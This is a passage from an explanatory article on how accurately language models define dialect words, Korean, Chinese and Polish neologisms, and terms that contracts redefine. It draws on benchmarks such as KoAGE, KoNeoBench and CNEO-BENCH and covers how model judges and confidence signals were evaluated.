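Tajik is closely related to Persian, which has far more text, but Tajik is mostly written in the Cyrillic alphabet and Persian in the Arabic one. Arabov and colleagues cite an evaluation in which almost all open multilingual models performed disastrously on Tajik script. Knowing a related language may therefore help little when the two are written differently. Mainz words pose a milder version of this problem, since many are standard German words in an unfamiliar spelling.

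The Mainz study can't show that more text would raise the scores, because nobody trained the models on more of the dialect. Work on Tajik comes closer. Arabov and colleagues describe the Soro models, which are versions of Google's Gemma 3 trained further on 1.9 billion tokens of Tajik. On Tajik tests of general knowledge, language and exam questions, Soro models did significantly better than Gemma 3 models of the same size. Those weren't definition tests, but the results suggest that training on more text in a language can close part of such a gap.

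### How the parts of a dialect word mislead

Mainz University chose the word "Rachebutzer", which means sour wine, to illustrate how a model misinterprets the dialect. Standard German has a colloquial word, "Rachenputzer", literally "throat cleaner", for a harsh wine or spirit. The dialect form has a "b" instead of a "p" and lacks the "n", so its first part looks like "Rache", the standard German word for revenge. A model that reads the parts as standard German starts with the wrong word, and even a model that works out the literal meaning "throat cleaner" might define it as a medicine or a brush.

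"Mauldabbezierer" seems to combine "Maul", a coarse word for the mouth, with "Tapezierer", someone who hangs wallpaper. The dictionary explains it as a playful compliment for a good wine. Taken literally, both this word and the earlier one suggest a person or thing that does a job on the mouth or throat, but the earlier one is an insult to a wine. A reader couldn't tell from the parts which word is the compliment.

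Other words have no German parts that hint at their meaning. "Schwollescheer", a member of a cavalry troop, probably comes from the French "chevau-léger", a light horseman. "Schimmes" means hunger and resembles no standard German word for it. But the second half of "Bitzelwasser", carbonated mineral water, is "Wasser", so a model can work out most of the meaning from the parts.

Bui and colleagues don't quote any of the wrong definitions in their paper, so it is unclear how many came from misreading a word's parts, how many were unrelated guesses, and how many would have sounded convincing to someone from outside Mainz.

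### Worked examples and extracted rules

A model that knows standard German might be able to learn how the Mainz dialect regularly differs from it. Bui and colleagues tried to teach Llama 3.3 70B these differences in two ways. They first added dialect words and their definitions from the 250 training words to the prompt. Without these examples, accuracy was 6.27%. Ten randomly chosen examples raised it to 7.67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Fifty examples chosen because their spelling resembled the test word's raised it to 9.24%, a statistically significant gain of 55 words over using no examples.

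The researchers measured similarity by edit distance, the number of letters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into another. Similar spelling can reveal a shared root or ending, but it doesn't show what an unrelated word means. Adding more examples didn't consistently help either. In trials on the 250 words set aside for choosing settings, accuracy was 11.2% with ten random examples and 8% with fifty.

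In the second approach, the researchers gave all 250 training words to another model, DeepSeek-R1. They asked it to find a similar standard German word for each, then write rules for converting one form into the other. Adding these rules to the prompt raised Llama's accuracy to 8.37%. This gain of 39 words was also statistically significant.

Some of the rules were poor. One changes the dialect ending "-che" to the standard "-chen", but its example converts "Bobbelche" to "Bobby". Another is to use the definition to guide the choice of word, which doesn't help a model that has to produce the definition. Others were sound, such as the rule that dialect "aa" often corresponds to standard "ei", as in "Gaawer" for "Geifer" (drool).

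Even perfect spelling rules could only turn "Aaweiderworschd" into the standard German "Arbeiterwurst", which gives no hint that the word means a pickled cucumber. The model can learn that meaning only from a source that records it.

The models did even worse when they had to produce the dialect word from its definition. They averaged 0.56%, compared with 58.77% for the same task in English. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the dictionary's spelling exactly. Even the dialect's name has two spellings, "Meenzerisch" and "Määnzerisch", so the models may have lost some points for reasonable variants.

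### What the Mainz scores can support

The prompt instructed models to write only a definition. A model that followed it could not decline to answer or warn that its definition might be wrong. The study therefore measures how many meanings the models lacked, but doesn't show how often they would guess if allowed to decline.

The prompt included the fact that the word came from Mainz, which made the task easier in this respect than an ordinary question. A reader who met "Schlobb" in a novel might not know that, and would probably ask what it meant without mentioning a dialect.

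The models also answered each question only once, always choosing the most probable next token. Choosing tokens this way makes the test easier to repeat, but a single answer can't show which mistakes a model would make consistently.

The judge was also one of the models tested, and it came first on both vocabularies. It beat Gemma 3 27B by only 14 words on the dialect, so a slight preference for its own phrasing could explain that lead. But the judge did see the dictionary's definition, which improved the marking of the better models' answers in the Spanish study.

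Bui and colleagues checked 100 verdicts by hand and found that 92% of the 50 "same" verdicts and all 50 "different" verdicts were right. They conclude that the published scores are close to an upper limit. If 8% of the accepted dialect definitions were wrong, average accuracy would fall from 4.24% to about 3.9%. The same error rate would lower the English average from 86.89% to about 80%.

The check gives weaker evidence that the judge rarely rejected correct definitions. By the Wilson formula, a perfect result on 50 verdicts is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%. About 96% of all dialect verdicts were "different", so even a small error rate among them could mean that many correct definitions were rejected. If 7% of those verdicts were wrong, true average accuracy would be about 11%, more than twice the published figure but still far below the English one.

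The main cause of the gap is most likely the difference in how much text contains the words, but the study doesn't isolate it. The dialect words also come from another language and differ from the English ones in spelling and age. A test on rare standard German words would have separated some of these effects.

The results also do not show that chatbots now fail on German dialects in general. Inside IT's *KIs lügen auch auf Schweizerdeutsch* (2026) reports that a company called Intochat tested five newer commercial models on 50 typical customer messages, each in Swiss German and standard German. The models picked up 97.8% to 100% of the key information in Swiss German and 99.3% to 100% in standard German.

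That test was much easier than defining isolated words. A customer's message supplies context, most of its words are common, and a model can get one word wrong and still identify the request. Swiss people also often write dialect in text messages, so the models' training data probably contains more of it than of Mainz dialect. Someone would have to test the newer models on the Mainz words to find out whether they can define "Rachebutzer".

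### Words that dictionaries cover well

For well-documented words, even older models could be very accurate. *Word Definitions from Large Language Models* (Pham, Wong and colleagues, 2023) compared definitions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with those in three English dictionaries, including Merriam-Webster. The researchers took the 1,000 most frequent words on a list of about 247,000, plus words from four less frequent bands, the last starting at rank 50,000. After they removed words that lacked a definition in any of the sources, 2,512 remained.

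The researchers then read the 50 pairs in which GPT-4's definition differed most from Merriam-Webster's, by a computed distance. GPT-4 answered that it didn't know two of the words, "cordier" and "imon". The researchers judged 47 of the 48 definitions it gave to be similar to the dictionary's. The exception was "Acton", which GPT-4 defined as a place and Merriam-Webster as a person. This definition is wrong by Merriam-Webster's standard, but it would hardly mislead anyone, because Acton is also a real place.

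GPT-4 doesn't seem to have achieved this by reproducing dictionary entries. Some of the models' definitions shared long phrases with published ones, but Merriam-Webster and Dictionary.com shared phrases of more than five words with each other about twice as often as either did with any model.

Definitions of rare words were about as good as those of common ones. GPT-4's definitions of the rarest words had an average distance from Merriam-Webster's of 0.29 or 0.30, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.34 or 0.37 for the most frequent words. This is consistent with the Mainz result because a word that is rare in English can still appear many thousands of times in a very large collection of text, and every word in this test had an entry in three dictionaries.

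### Whether distance would find a plausible wrong sense

Pham and colleagues found their 50 pairs with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. For two lists $u$ and $v$, the distance in the averages above is

$$1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction. To pick the 50 pairs, the researchers used the ordinary straight-line distance between the lists instead.

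This is a sensible way to look for gross errors. Defining "lavacaras" as "washbasin" instead of "flatterer" would probably produce a large distance, because the two meanings have little in common. But a model that defined "Rachebutzer" as a strong brandy would also be wrong, and its definition would be close to the correct one, "sour wine", because both are drinks. The method can therefore miss wrong meanings that are close to the right one, though these can also mislead readers if they fit the word.

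Distance also reflects things other than errors. Pham and colleagues report that the largest distances came from answers stating that the word was unknown. Most of the other pairs on the list were correct definitions with different wording. GPT-3.5 seemed slightly better than GPT-4 by average distance, but it failed to recognise 16 of the 50 words the researchers read, compared with two for GPT-4.

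One mismatch in 48 is good evidence that GPT-4 seldom gave a definition wildly different from Merriam-Webster's. It is much weaker evidence about subtle errors, which could be among the 2,462 pairs that nobody read, so it isn't an error rate for the whole vocabulary. A random sample would have been better for counting subtle errors.

*Towards Automated Lexicography* tests more directly whether measuring the similarity between texts can replace checking their meaning. Human annotators marked Japanese definitions for precision, the share of a model's senses that match one in the reference. The researchers then compared these marks with several automatic scores, including BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the words in two texts. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which runs from −1 to 1. The BERTScore variants reached between −0.11 and 0.16, close to no agreement, while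 the annotators agreed with one another at 0.53. GPT-5.5, which marked the definitions against written criteria, reached 0.56.

The same study found that recent models write good definitions of ordinary Japanese words. After seeing five worked examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.1 out of 100 for precision and 93.5 for recall, the share of reference senses it covered. It scored 93.3 for keeping its senses distinct and 95.2 for following the style guidelines. GPT-5.5 judged the definitions, including its own, but gave Claude the higher overall score.

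These scores come from 250 well-documented words, each of which occurred more than 320 times in a collection of about 104 million words. The researchers excluded obsolete words. Only precision bears directly on wrong definitions. The reference covers senses familiar to most native speakers today, so a model also lost points for a genuine but unusual sense. A score of 92.1 therefore doesn't mean that the other 7.9% of senses were false, and the same penalty may partly explain why Wiktionary scored only 72.3.

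Some of the lost points were for real errors, even on very common words. For "ōkii" (big), Claude gave a correct sense about size, but also one about a person who doesn't worry about small things, which the word doesn't have in modern Japanese. The researchers suggest that the model confused "ōkii" with "hiroi" (broad), because a Japanese phrase that literally means "having a broad heart" describes such a person. English speakers also call generous people big-hearted, so an English-speaking learner would have little reason to doubt the extra sense.

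## New words in Korean, Chinese and Polish

Recent models define most well-documented words correctly, but they can't have learned a word that people began to use after the training cutoff, the date on which their training text ends. They also have trouble with words that appeared shortly before the cutoff, because people had written them only a few times by then.

Measuring this effect requires knowing how old each word is. Kim and colleagues built KoAGE, published in October 2026, from 4,271 Korean neologisms, each labelled with the year of its first known use. They compared 21 models on words from before and after each model's cutoff.

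### How the researchers found and dated the words

Most of the words (2,954) come from books in which lexicographers had described recent neologisms. To find others, Kim and colleagues searched web search results and 12.8 million documents, including newspapers, chat messages, video comments and transcripts of conversations. They used programs to look for words missing from known vocabulary, phrases such as "the neologism X", and common patterns of word-building. For example, the ending "-rini", from "eorini" (child), forms words for a novice at something.

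This produced 3.9 million candidates, including many names and typing errors. A program ranked them by their resemblance to known neologisms, and a language model examined the top 2,000 alongside dated examples of their use. A Korean-language expert checked 200 of the words that the automatic searches had accepted and judged 95.5% of them to be neologisms.

To date a word, the researchers used a dated source where one existed, and otherwise the earliest use they could find in the same sense. Their dates fell within a year of the lexicographers' dates for 90% of the words they could check. Some words will still be older than their earliest recorded use, so a few counted as later than a model's cutoff may predate it. For models without a published cutoff, the researchers used the release date, which is later than the true cutoff. Both errors would make the gap between earlier and later words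 look smaller than it is.

The definition test used the 2,504 words that first appeared in 2020 or later. The model had to define each word in one sentence, or write "don't know" instead of guessing. A model judge from a different company then compared each answer with the reference definition. It marked a definition as exact if it described the same thing and the same use, partly right if it gave a related meaning with a different scope or focus, and wrong if it gave a different meaning, an outdated sense or a literal reading of the word's parts.

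### What changes at the cutoff

When shown only the word, the 13 commercial models gave exact definitions for an average of 34.7% of the words from before their cutoffs and 11.1% of those from after. The eight open-weight models averaged 11.1% and 1.1%. The table shows the share of exact definitions for eight of the models, with the word alone and with one example sentence.

| Model | Training cutoff | Word alone, before cutoff | Word alone, after cutoff | With a sentence, before cutoff | With a sentence, after cutoff |
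|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | January 2025 | 64.9% | 25.8% | 71.9% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | February 2026 | 57.5% | 19.5% | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 51.2% | 21.2% | 70.9% | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 40.8% | 11.2% | 62.2% | 41.8% |
| Solar Pro 4 | February 2026 | 30.0% | 1.2% | 46.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 22.1% | 7.1% | 45.2% | 31.6% |
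| EXAONE 4.5 33B | December 2024 | 17.8% | 1.7% | 42.2% | 22.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 0.9% | 0.1% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Solar and EXAONE come from Korean companies but had no visible advantage. The "after" columns are a poor basis for ranking the models because each model has its own set of later words. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1,474, while GPT-5.6 sol had only 82, so its result has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Most of the models that can reason before answering ran at their lowest setting, so they might do somewhat better with more time.

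Models' knowledge of new words declines well before their training cutoff. Among the words that Kim and colleagues collected from the web, GPT-5.6 sol defined 69% of those from 2020, 57% of those from 2024, 42% of those from 2025 and 26% of those from 2026. Each of the five models they followed in detail could define only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year, and several models outside that group did worse. A model's vocabulary is therefore less up to date than its published cutoff suggests.

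The likely reason is that a new word has had less time to appear in writing. In the researchers' collection, the typical word appeared in 14 documents if it was at least five years old at a model's cutoff, but in only 6 if it was less than two years old. Models did better on words with more mentions and, among words with the same number of mentions, they did better on older ones. The collection is a stand-in for the models' training text, which most companies don't publish.

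The cutoff explains only part of the failures, since the commercial models also failed to give exact definitions for almost two thirds of the earlier words. Among the earlier words, they defined 28% of blends, which join pieces of words, and 23% of abbreviations, compared with 39% of fixed sequences of nouns.

The commercial models defined 19.5% of the words from after their training cutoff whose parts made the meaning clear, but only 1.9% of those whose parts revealed little. They probably worked out most of these meanings from the parts, because any text from after the cutoff that slipped into their training data would have helped with both kinds of word.

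### How a wrong guess about the parts becomes a wrong meaning

The same method fails when a word's parts can be read in more than one way. Lee and colleagues tested this in KoNeoBench, which covers 1,785 Korean neologisms from news articles. They gave nine models 396 blends and abbreviations and asked which words each one was formed from.

One of the blends is "helseudak". It joins "hel", from the English word "hell", to the end of "Koseudak", the Korean spelling of Kosdaq, a South Korean stock market. GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models, instead answered "helseu" (health) and "dakteo" (doctor). The two readings produce exactly the same syllables:

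| Reading | First word | Second word | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | hel (hell) | ko-seu-dak (Kosdaq) | hel + seu-dak |
| GPT-5.4 | hel-seu (health) | dak-teo (doctor) | hel-seu + dak |

The prompt told GPT-5.4 to check that its parts could be recombined into the original word, but the wrong parts, "health" and "doctor", also pass this check. A definition based on them would describe some kind of health adviser, while the real parts, "hell" and "Kosdaq", suggest a bitter nickname for a stock market. The health adviser definition is an illustration, because the study asked the model only for the parts here. Someone who knew Korean but not the word could easily accept it, because the wrong parts go together more naturally than the real ones.

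A smaller mistake about a word's parts may be harder to notice. "Ohaun" combines the first syllables of "oneul" (today), "haru" (day) and "undong" (exercise), and means exercising as a daily habit. GPT-5.4 got the first and last words right but replaced "haru" with "hache" (lower body). "Ohaun" would then mean today's leg workout, which would make sense in many sentences about fitness.

Lee and colleagues scored the parts with two measures. Coverage $c$ is the share of the true source words that the model found in the right position, and precision $p$ is the share of its proposed words that were right. The overall score combines them:

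$$F_1=\frac{2cp}{c+p}$$

"Ohaun" scores 0.67, because two of the three words were right on both measures, and "helseudak" scores 0. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.50, and the average across all nine models was 0.27. Linguistics students did significantly better than GPT-5.4 on a sample of 50 words. The researchers doubt that training cutoffs alone explain the low scores, since the words first appeared between 2020 and 2024 and most of the models came out later.

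In a separate task, the models had to define the words. The instructions required a direct and assertive definition, with no option to decline, so a model that followed them had to guess when it didn't know a word. Given only the word, GPT-5.4 averaged 7.49 points out of 10, and the nine models averaged 5.93.

Those averages overstate how well the models defined the words, because a completely wrong definition can earn five points, three for style and two more if neither it nor the reference definition expresses an attitude such as mockery or praise. When the researchers added an example sentence, scores for meaning rose considerably, but scores for style changed little because the models could already write in the style of a dictionary even when they got the meaning wrong.

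Kim and colleagues also give two examples of misreadings in KoAGE. One is "naesegabul", an abbreviation of a longer phrase, which a model read as "naese" (the next life) plus "gabul" (an advance on wages). The other is the Korean spelling of "TACO trade". In financial slang, TACO stands for "Trump always chickens out", and the trade is a bet that he will withdraw a threat such as a new tariff. A model can miss this meaning by reading "taco" as the ordinary word.

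### A low score can hide caution

KoAGE's headline figures don't show how often models gave definitions like these, because Kim and colleagues counted "don't know" answers as wrong and published no separate total for them.

A smaller experiment counted partly right answers separately. Of 53 words from after its cutoff, GPT-5.6 sol defined 23% exactly and 15% partly. The other 62% of its answers were wrong or declined. With web search, that share fell to 7%. It fell from 74% to 15% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 78% to 31% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Search is clearly worth using for new words, but these figures combine wrong and declined answers, so they don't show how many of the remaining answers would have misled anyone.

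The results of two EXAONE models suggest that the difference can be large. Of 839 words that aren't simple combinations of their parts, the older EXAONE 3.0 defined 115 exactly, and it was wrong or declined to answer on 595. Its other 129 definitions must have been partly right. The newer and larger EXAONE 4.0 defined 3 words exactly and at most 2 partly right, and it was wrong or declined to answer on the other 834.

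EXAONE 4.0 most likely wrote "don't know" for nearly every word when it had no context. If it had been guessing, it should have come close to the meaning more than twice in 839 words. It also seems to have known enough Korean and handled the answer format, because with an example sentence it exactly defined 29.2% of the words from before its cutoff. If it did mostly answer "don't know", it misled people far less often than readers might assume from its score of 1.2% on those earlier words. EXAONE 3.0 scored 22.5% on the same measure, but it may have given hundreds of wrong definitions.

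### Choosing the right word without knowing its meaning

With an example sentence, the commercial models' share of exact definitions rose from 34.7% to 51.7% for earlier words and from 11.1% to 31.2% for later ones. The comparison is approximate because only 1,819 of the 2,504 words had suitable sentences. Still, people who ask a chatbot about a new word are likely to get a better definition if they include the sentence in which it appeared.

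Kim and colleagues also removed the new word from a sentence and asked models to choose it from four options. The commercial models chose correctly 91.1% of the time for earlier words and 83.3% for later ones. Even for words they had defined wrongly or declined to define, they chose correctly 85.9% of the time.

Blind guessing explains little of this. If a model truly knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, its expected score is

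$$k+\frac{1-k}{4}$$

A score of 85.9% then corresponds to a $k$ of about 81%. But "knowing the answer" here only means knowing which word fits the gap, and a model can often work that out by ruling out the other words.

In one item from CNEO-BENCH, Zhao and colleagues' test of Chinese neologisms, someone watches anime, reads manga and plays mobile games, and the test-taker must choose what that person is a keen fan of. The options are KPI, ACG, PDF and CPU, and the answer is ACG, which stands for "anime, comics, games". A person who had never seen "ACG" could still pick it, because the other options don't fit the description. The same person would have to guess or decline if asked to define "ACG" without the sentence.

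In KoAGE, the incorrect options were another neologism formed in the same way as the correct answer, a candidate the researchers had rejected, and a near-synonym that clashed with the sentence. A second model checked that none of them fitted the gap. This makes the question fair, since only one answer is right, but it also makes the wrong options easier to eliminate. When commercial models chose wrongly, they picked the near-synonym 48% of the time and the neologism formed in the same way 43% of the time.

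The gap test and the definition test shared 1,225 words, mostly in the same sentences, so their results can be compared directly. For words that a commercial model had failed to define without a sentence, it chose the right option in the gap test 86.2% of the time. When given the sentence, it defined the word exactly 37.5% of the time and at least partly correctly 70.5% of the time. So in at least 16% of cases, a model picked the right word but then defined it wrongly or declined to define it, and a multiple-choice test would have credited it with knowing that word.

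Scores on such tests also depend heavily on the incorrect options. Four open-weight models took the fill-in-the-blank tests in both KoAGE and KoNeoBench, and each scored between 27 and 34 percentage points lower on KoNeoBench. KoNeoBench has five options per question instead of four. One of the incorrect options was written to be plausible in the sentence, and models chose it more often than the other incorrect ones. The best model, GPT-5.4, got 66% right. A model's scores on the two tests can't both measure how many new Korean words it understands, and neither score can replace reading the model's definitions.

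### Chinese puns that models explain and then lose

A model can define a new word correctly and then fail to work with it, just as GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme but didn't follow it. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models on 4,759 Chinese neologisms. Kimi-K2.5 did best, defining 67.74% correctly, and most models scored below 40%. Three native speakers defined a sample of the words from memory and averaged 85.63%. The researchers didn't separate the words by date, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from training cutoffs.

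Many of the words are puns. Chinese speakers online may replace the characters of a phrase with others that sound similar, so that "shi le zhi" (to have lost one's wits) appears as characters for "stone", "joy" and "will". After the models had defined each pun, the researchers gave them a sentence containing it and asked for the original phrase. Kimi-K2.5 correctly explained that the pun on "shi le zhi" means losing one's reason, but it gave the original phrase as a similar-looking word that means dementia.

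DeepSeek-V3.2 made a more surprising mistake with "river crab", a joke about censorship that works because it sounds like the word for "harmony". The model's definition explained this and named "harmony", but when the model was then asked which word the joke replaces, it answered "delete", which is related in meaning.

Even when a model defined a pun of this kind correctly, it often failed to restore the original. Among the five models examined closely, the failure rate ranged from 24.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 54.1% for Gemma 3 27B. For words split into the components of their characters, Kimi-K2.5 failed on 39% and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 57%, but the test included only 23 such words.

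Some of these failures are harmless, because the answer had to match the original exactly. Kimi-K2.5 got no credit for explaining "3Q" as the sound of "thank you" and then giving the Chinese word for thanks as the original. But only 38% of its failures on puns written in Chinese characters were explanations or paraphrases. In 33% it gave some other expression, and in 27% it repeated the pun. A follow-up question can therefore produce a wrong meaning even when the first answer was right.

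Zhao and colleagues suggest that training text often contains these expressions but seldom explains where they come from, though they didn't test this. KoAGE reports a related result for Korean. When commercial models had to identify how a word was formed, seeing its definition improved their accuracy by 5.3 points for words they couldn't define, but by only 0.2 points for words they could. For these models, knowing what a word means seems partly separate from knowing how it was formed.

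As in the Spanish test, models often failed on the same words. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 all failed to define 1,058 of the 4,759 words (22%). Example sentences helped more. With one sentence, models could define 37% to 50% of these difficult words, and with three, 53% to 67%. But a language model that had been given the definitions wrote the sentences, so they may make the meaning clearer than ordinary writing does.

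In the Chinese test, the judge sometimes failed correct definitions of borrowed words because they left out the word's origin. Some of the native speakers correctly defined "hajimi" as a cat but lost the point because they didn't mention that the word comes from Japanese. The models may have lost points in the same way.

### When a model judge prefers a model's definition

All of these studies used models as judges, and a Polish study shows that it matters what the judge is asked. In *NEON*, Tomaszewska, Czerski and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that finds new Polish words in news feeds and drafts definitions for them. They tested two models on 81 words that a University of Warsaw dictionary of neologisms registered in 2024.

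| Model | Word alone | With three example sentences | With five example sentences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 of 81 | 69 of 81 | 71 of 81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35 of 81 | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

The gain is much larger than in KoAGE, probably because the models were given more sentences and the judge could only mark definitions correct or incorrect. If partly right definitions count, the commercial models in KoAGE also reached 80.6% on the 1,225 shared words when given a single sentence.

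In the Polish study, GPT-4o judged the definitions. Its training cutoff was October 2023, but it had the dictionary's definition to compare with. It agreed well with three human annotators on whether a definition was correct, though two of them were somewhat stricter than GPT-4o and one was more lenient.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o and three human annotators whether the model's definition or the dictionary's was better. They shuffled the order of the definitions and didn't tell the annotators who had written which. GPT-4o preferred Llama's definition for 46 words and the dictionary's for 30, with 5 draws. It preferred DeepSeek-R1's definition for 49 words and the dictionary's for 23, with 9 draws. All three annotators chose the models' definitions less often than GPT-4o did.

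This second question encourages the judge to reward style, readability and brevity as well as accuracy, and a wrong definition can have the first three. In KoNeoBench, the model judge, Gemini, was similarly lenient. It marked GPT-5.4's definitions more generously than a lexicographer who rescored 250 of them, especially on conciseness, dictionary style and unsupported claims. Its marks for meaning were closer to the lexicographer's.

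The preference could also affect future dictionaries. Nam, Lee and Jung explore how language models could help lexicographers extract new words and compile entries in *Detection and Description of Neologisms in Korean Lexicography*. If an editor let a model choose between a colleague's draft and a generated one, a fluent but wrong definition could enter the dictionary and would then count as correct in later tests.

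## Familiar words that a contract redefines

Suppose an agreement requires a distributor to tell the manufacturer about any unauthorised use of the "Trademarks", which another clause limits to the names listed in an attachment, Exhibit A. The distributor then finds another company selling goods under a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. The distributor does not have to report it, although the duty would seem to cover it if "Trademarks" had its ordinary meaning.

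The agreement is real and comes from Wu and Xiao's *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (November 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra answered wrongly when given only the reporting clause, but correctly when also given the definition. The clause does not indicate the narrow meaning, because its drafters could expect readers to have the whole contract. A dictionary would support the model's reading, so checking one would not reveal the mistake.

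Chatbots that answer questions about long documents often work from a few passages that a search program selects. In Wu and Xiao's trials with contracts, only 29% to 44% of these selections included the relevant definition. Someone who pastes a single clause into a chatbot leaves out the definition too.

### Questions with and without the definition

Wu and Xiao used language models to draft four sets of multiple-choice questions. For the first, they made up the vocabulary of a trading desk and a restaurant group, which included common words with new meanings, invented words, and words in their usual sense. The second set came from CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts. The other two came from the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities and from the documentation of a decentralised exchange, a service for trading cryptocurrencies without a central operator.

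Each question had four options and asked about a consequence of the contract's definition of a term, such as whether the distributor must report the similar name. The models never had to state a definition, but a wrong answer suggests that they applied the wrong one. They also couldn't decline to answer or ask to see the rest of the document, so the results don't show how often a chatbot would do either in practice.

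GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-6 Astra and two versions of DeepSeek Flash answered the questions, first without the definition and then with it. To check that the models could use a definition, Wu and Xiao also gave them 1,244 human-written questions in which the prompt assigned a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of these questions and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%. So the main difficulty for the two OpenAI models in the other tests was probably the missing definition.

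### Why familiar words caused more errors than invented ones

Two of the models answered the same 456 questions about the made-up vocabulary. Without the definitions, they made most of their errors on common words with a new meaning:

| Type of word | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Flash wrong | GPT-6 Astra wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Common word, new meaning | 156 | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 158 | 25.3% | 12.7% |
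| Word in its usual sense | 142 | 14.8% | 4.2% |

The models had trouble with rare words in the Spanish and Korean tests because their training text contained too few examples of them. Here the rarest words were the invented ones, which appear in no training text, yet the models did much better on them than on redefined common words. Random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time, so the models must have inferred the meanings of most of the invented words from the surrounding text.

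A familiar word makes that harder because it already has a meaning that fits. In many online games, for example, a "tank" is a player who takes hits to protect the group. If a message reads "our tank left, so we lost", a model could take "tank" to mean an armoured vehicle and the sentence would still make sense. If the message used a made-up word like "grolp" instead, the only clue to its meaning would be the rest of the message, which suggests someone or something the group depended on.

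The questions differed across the three types of word, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. The gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it, since GPT-6 Astra's error rate was almost nine times as high for redefined words as for words in their usual sense.

The Reddit results are less clear. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash missed 34.3% of questions about glossary terms and 23.5% of those about other words from the same communities, but GPT-6 Astra missed nearly the same share of each, 14.8% and 14.3%. This is possibly because Reddit is public, so a model may have learned some communities' meanings in training. It can't have learned the made-up vocabulary that way, and it is unlikely to have seen most private contracts.

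Asking a different chatbot would often not have helped. DeepSeek V4 Flash also failed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the roughly 29% we would expect if the two models' errors were unrelated.

### Whether doubtful answers can be recognised

If a model gave varied or low-confidence answers when a definition was missing, a chatbot could use that as a cue to look for the definition. Wu and Xiao tested three such warning signals with DeepSeek V4 Flash. For each question, they recorded one answer with the model choosing the most probable token at each step, then drew ten more with some randomness. They also asked the model how confident it was.

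The first signal is disagreement among the ten answers. If seven are B and three are C, the disagreement is 0.3. The second is the entropy of the votes, which also reflects how evenly they are spread:

$$H=-\sum_i v_i \ln v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the share of votes for option $i$. Seven votes for B and three for C give an entropy of 0.61, while ten identical answers give 0. The third signal is stated confidence, and a lower figure counts as a warning.

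Wu and Xiao used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a signal separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every wrong answer looks more doubtful than every right one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

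Suppose two wrong answers have disagreements of 0.4 and 0, and three right answers have 0.2, 0 and 0. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The first wrong answer has the higher disagreement in all three of its pairs, which gives 3 points. The second has the lower disagreement in one pair and ties in two, which adds 1 point, at half a point per tie. The AUROC is therefore 4/6, or about 0.67. The second wrong answer lowers the score because the model repeated it every time, just as it repeated two of the right ones.

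DeepSeek V4 Flash often repeated its errors in this way. The table gives the results by type of word. The counts of repeated errors come from 761 questions and the AUROC values from the 456 above.

| Type of word | Same wrong answer in all ten | Majority still wrong | AUROC, disagreement | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Common word, new meaning | 74 of 168 errors | 110 of 168 errors | 0.557 | 0.463 |
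| Invented word | 12 of 40 errors | 23 of 40 errors | 0.641 | 0.715 |
| Word in its usual sense | 7 of 21 errors | 9 of 21 errors | 0.603 | 0.644 |
| All | 93 of 229 errors | 142 of 229 errors | 0.616 | 0.617 |

Overall, 41% of the model's errors recurred in all ten further answers. Taking the majority answer left 65% of the errors on redefined words uncorrected. Entropy ranked the answers exactly as disagreement did, so its AUROC for redefined words was also 0.557.

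For redefined words, neither disagreement nor stated confidence has an AUROC clearly different from chance. The 95% range is 0.49 to 0.62 for disagreement and 0.38 to 0.55 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was more useful for invented words, whose unfamiliar form may make doubt more likely. When a common word has been redefined, someone who asks "are you sure?" learns almost nothing from the reply, although a confident reply may still be persuasive.

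For 61 of the 229 errors, all ten further answers agreed on the correct option. That should be rare if the first answer was the most probable one, and Wu and Xiao don't explain it. Some difference between the two runs may have made the first answers worse. If so, the share of errors that voting can correct would also be unreliable, but the AUROC values would still be low for errors that the model repeats.

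Wu and Xiao also tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that reports a confidence score with each answer. Without a definition, its score had an AUROC of 0.636 on contract questions. With a short definition that a model had drafted from the source, the AUROC rose to 0.868, and Jev's error rate fell from 32.3% to 11.3%. Jev's confidence was therefore a better guide to whether its answers were right when it had the definition. But the definition also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the two AUROC values describe different sets of errors.

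A small model could predict the errors much better, but only with the answer key. Wu and Xiao had Qwen2.5 7B assign a probability to each option without seeing the definition. The lower the probability of the correct option, the riskier they rated the question. These ratings predicted DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors with an AUROC of 0.848. In a test on contracts, GPT-5.6 Terra missed 1.0% of the questions in the lowest of five risk groups and 52.3% in the highest.

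This method is useful for choosing test questions, but it can't warn users because it requires an answer key, which they don't have. It also worked well for words in their usual sense, so it seems to measure how hard a question is in general. Counting how often a term occurs didn't work as a substitute, since neither frequency nor rarity had an AUROC above 0.63.

### What repaired the errors

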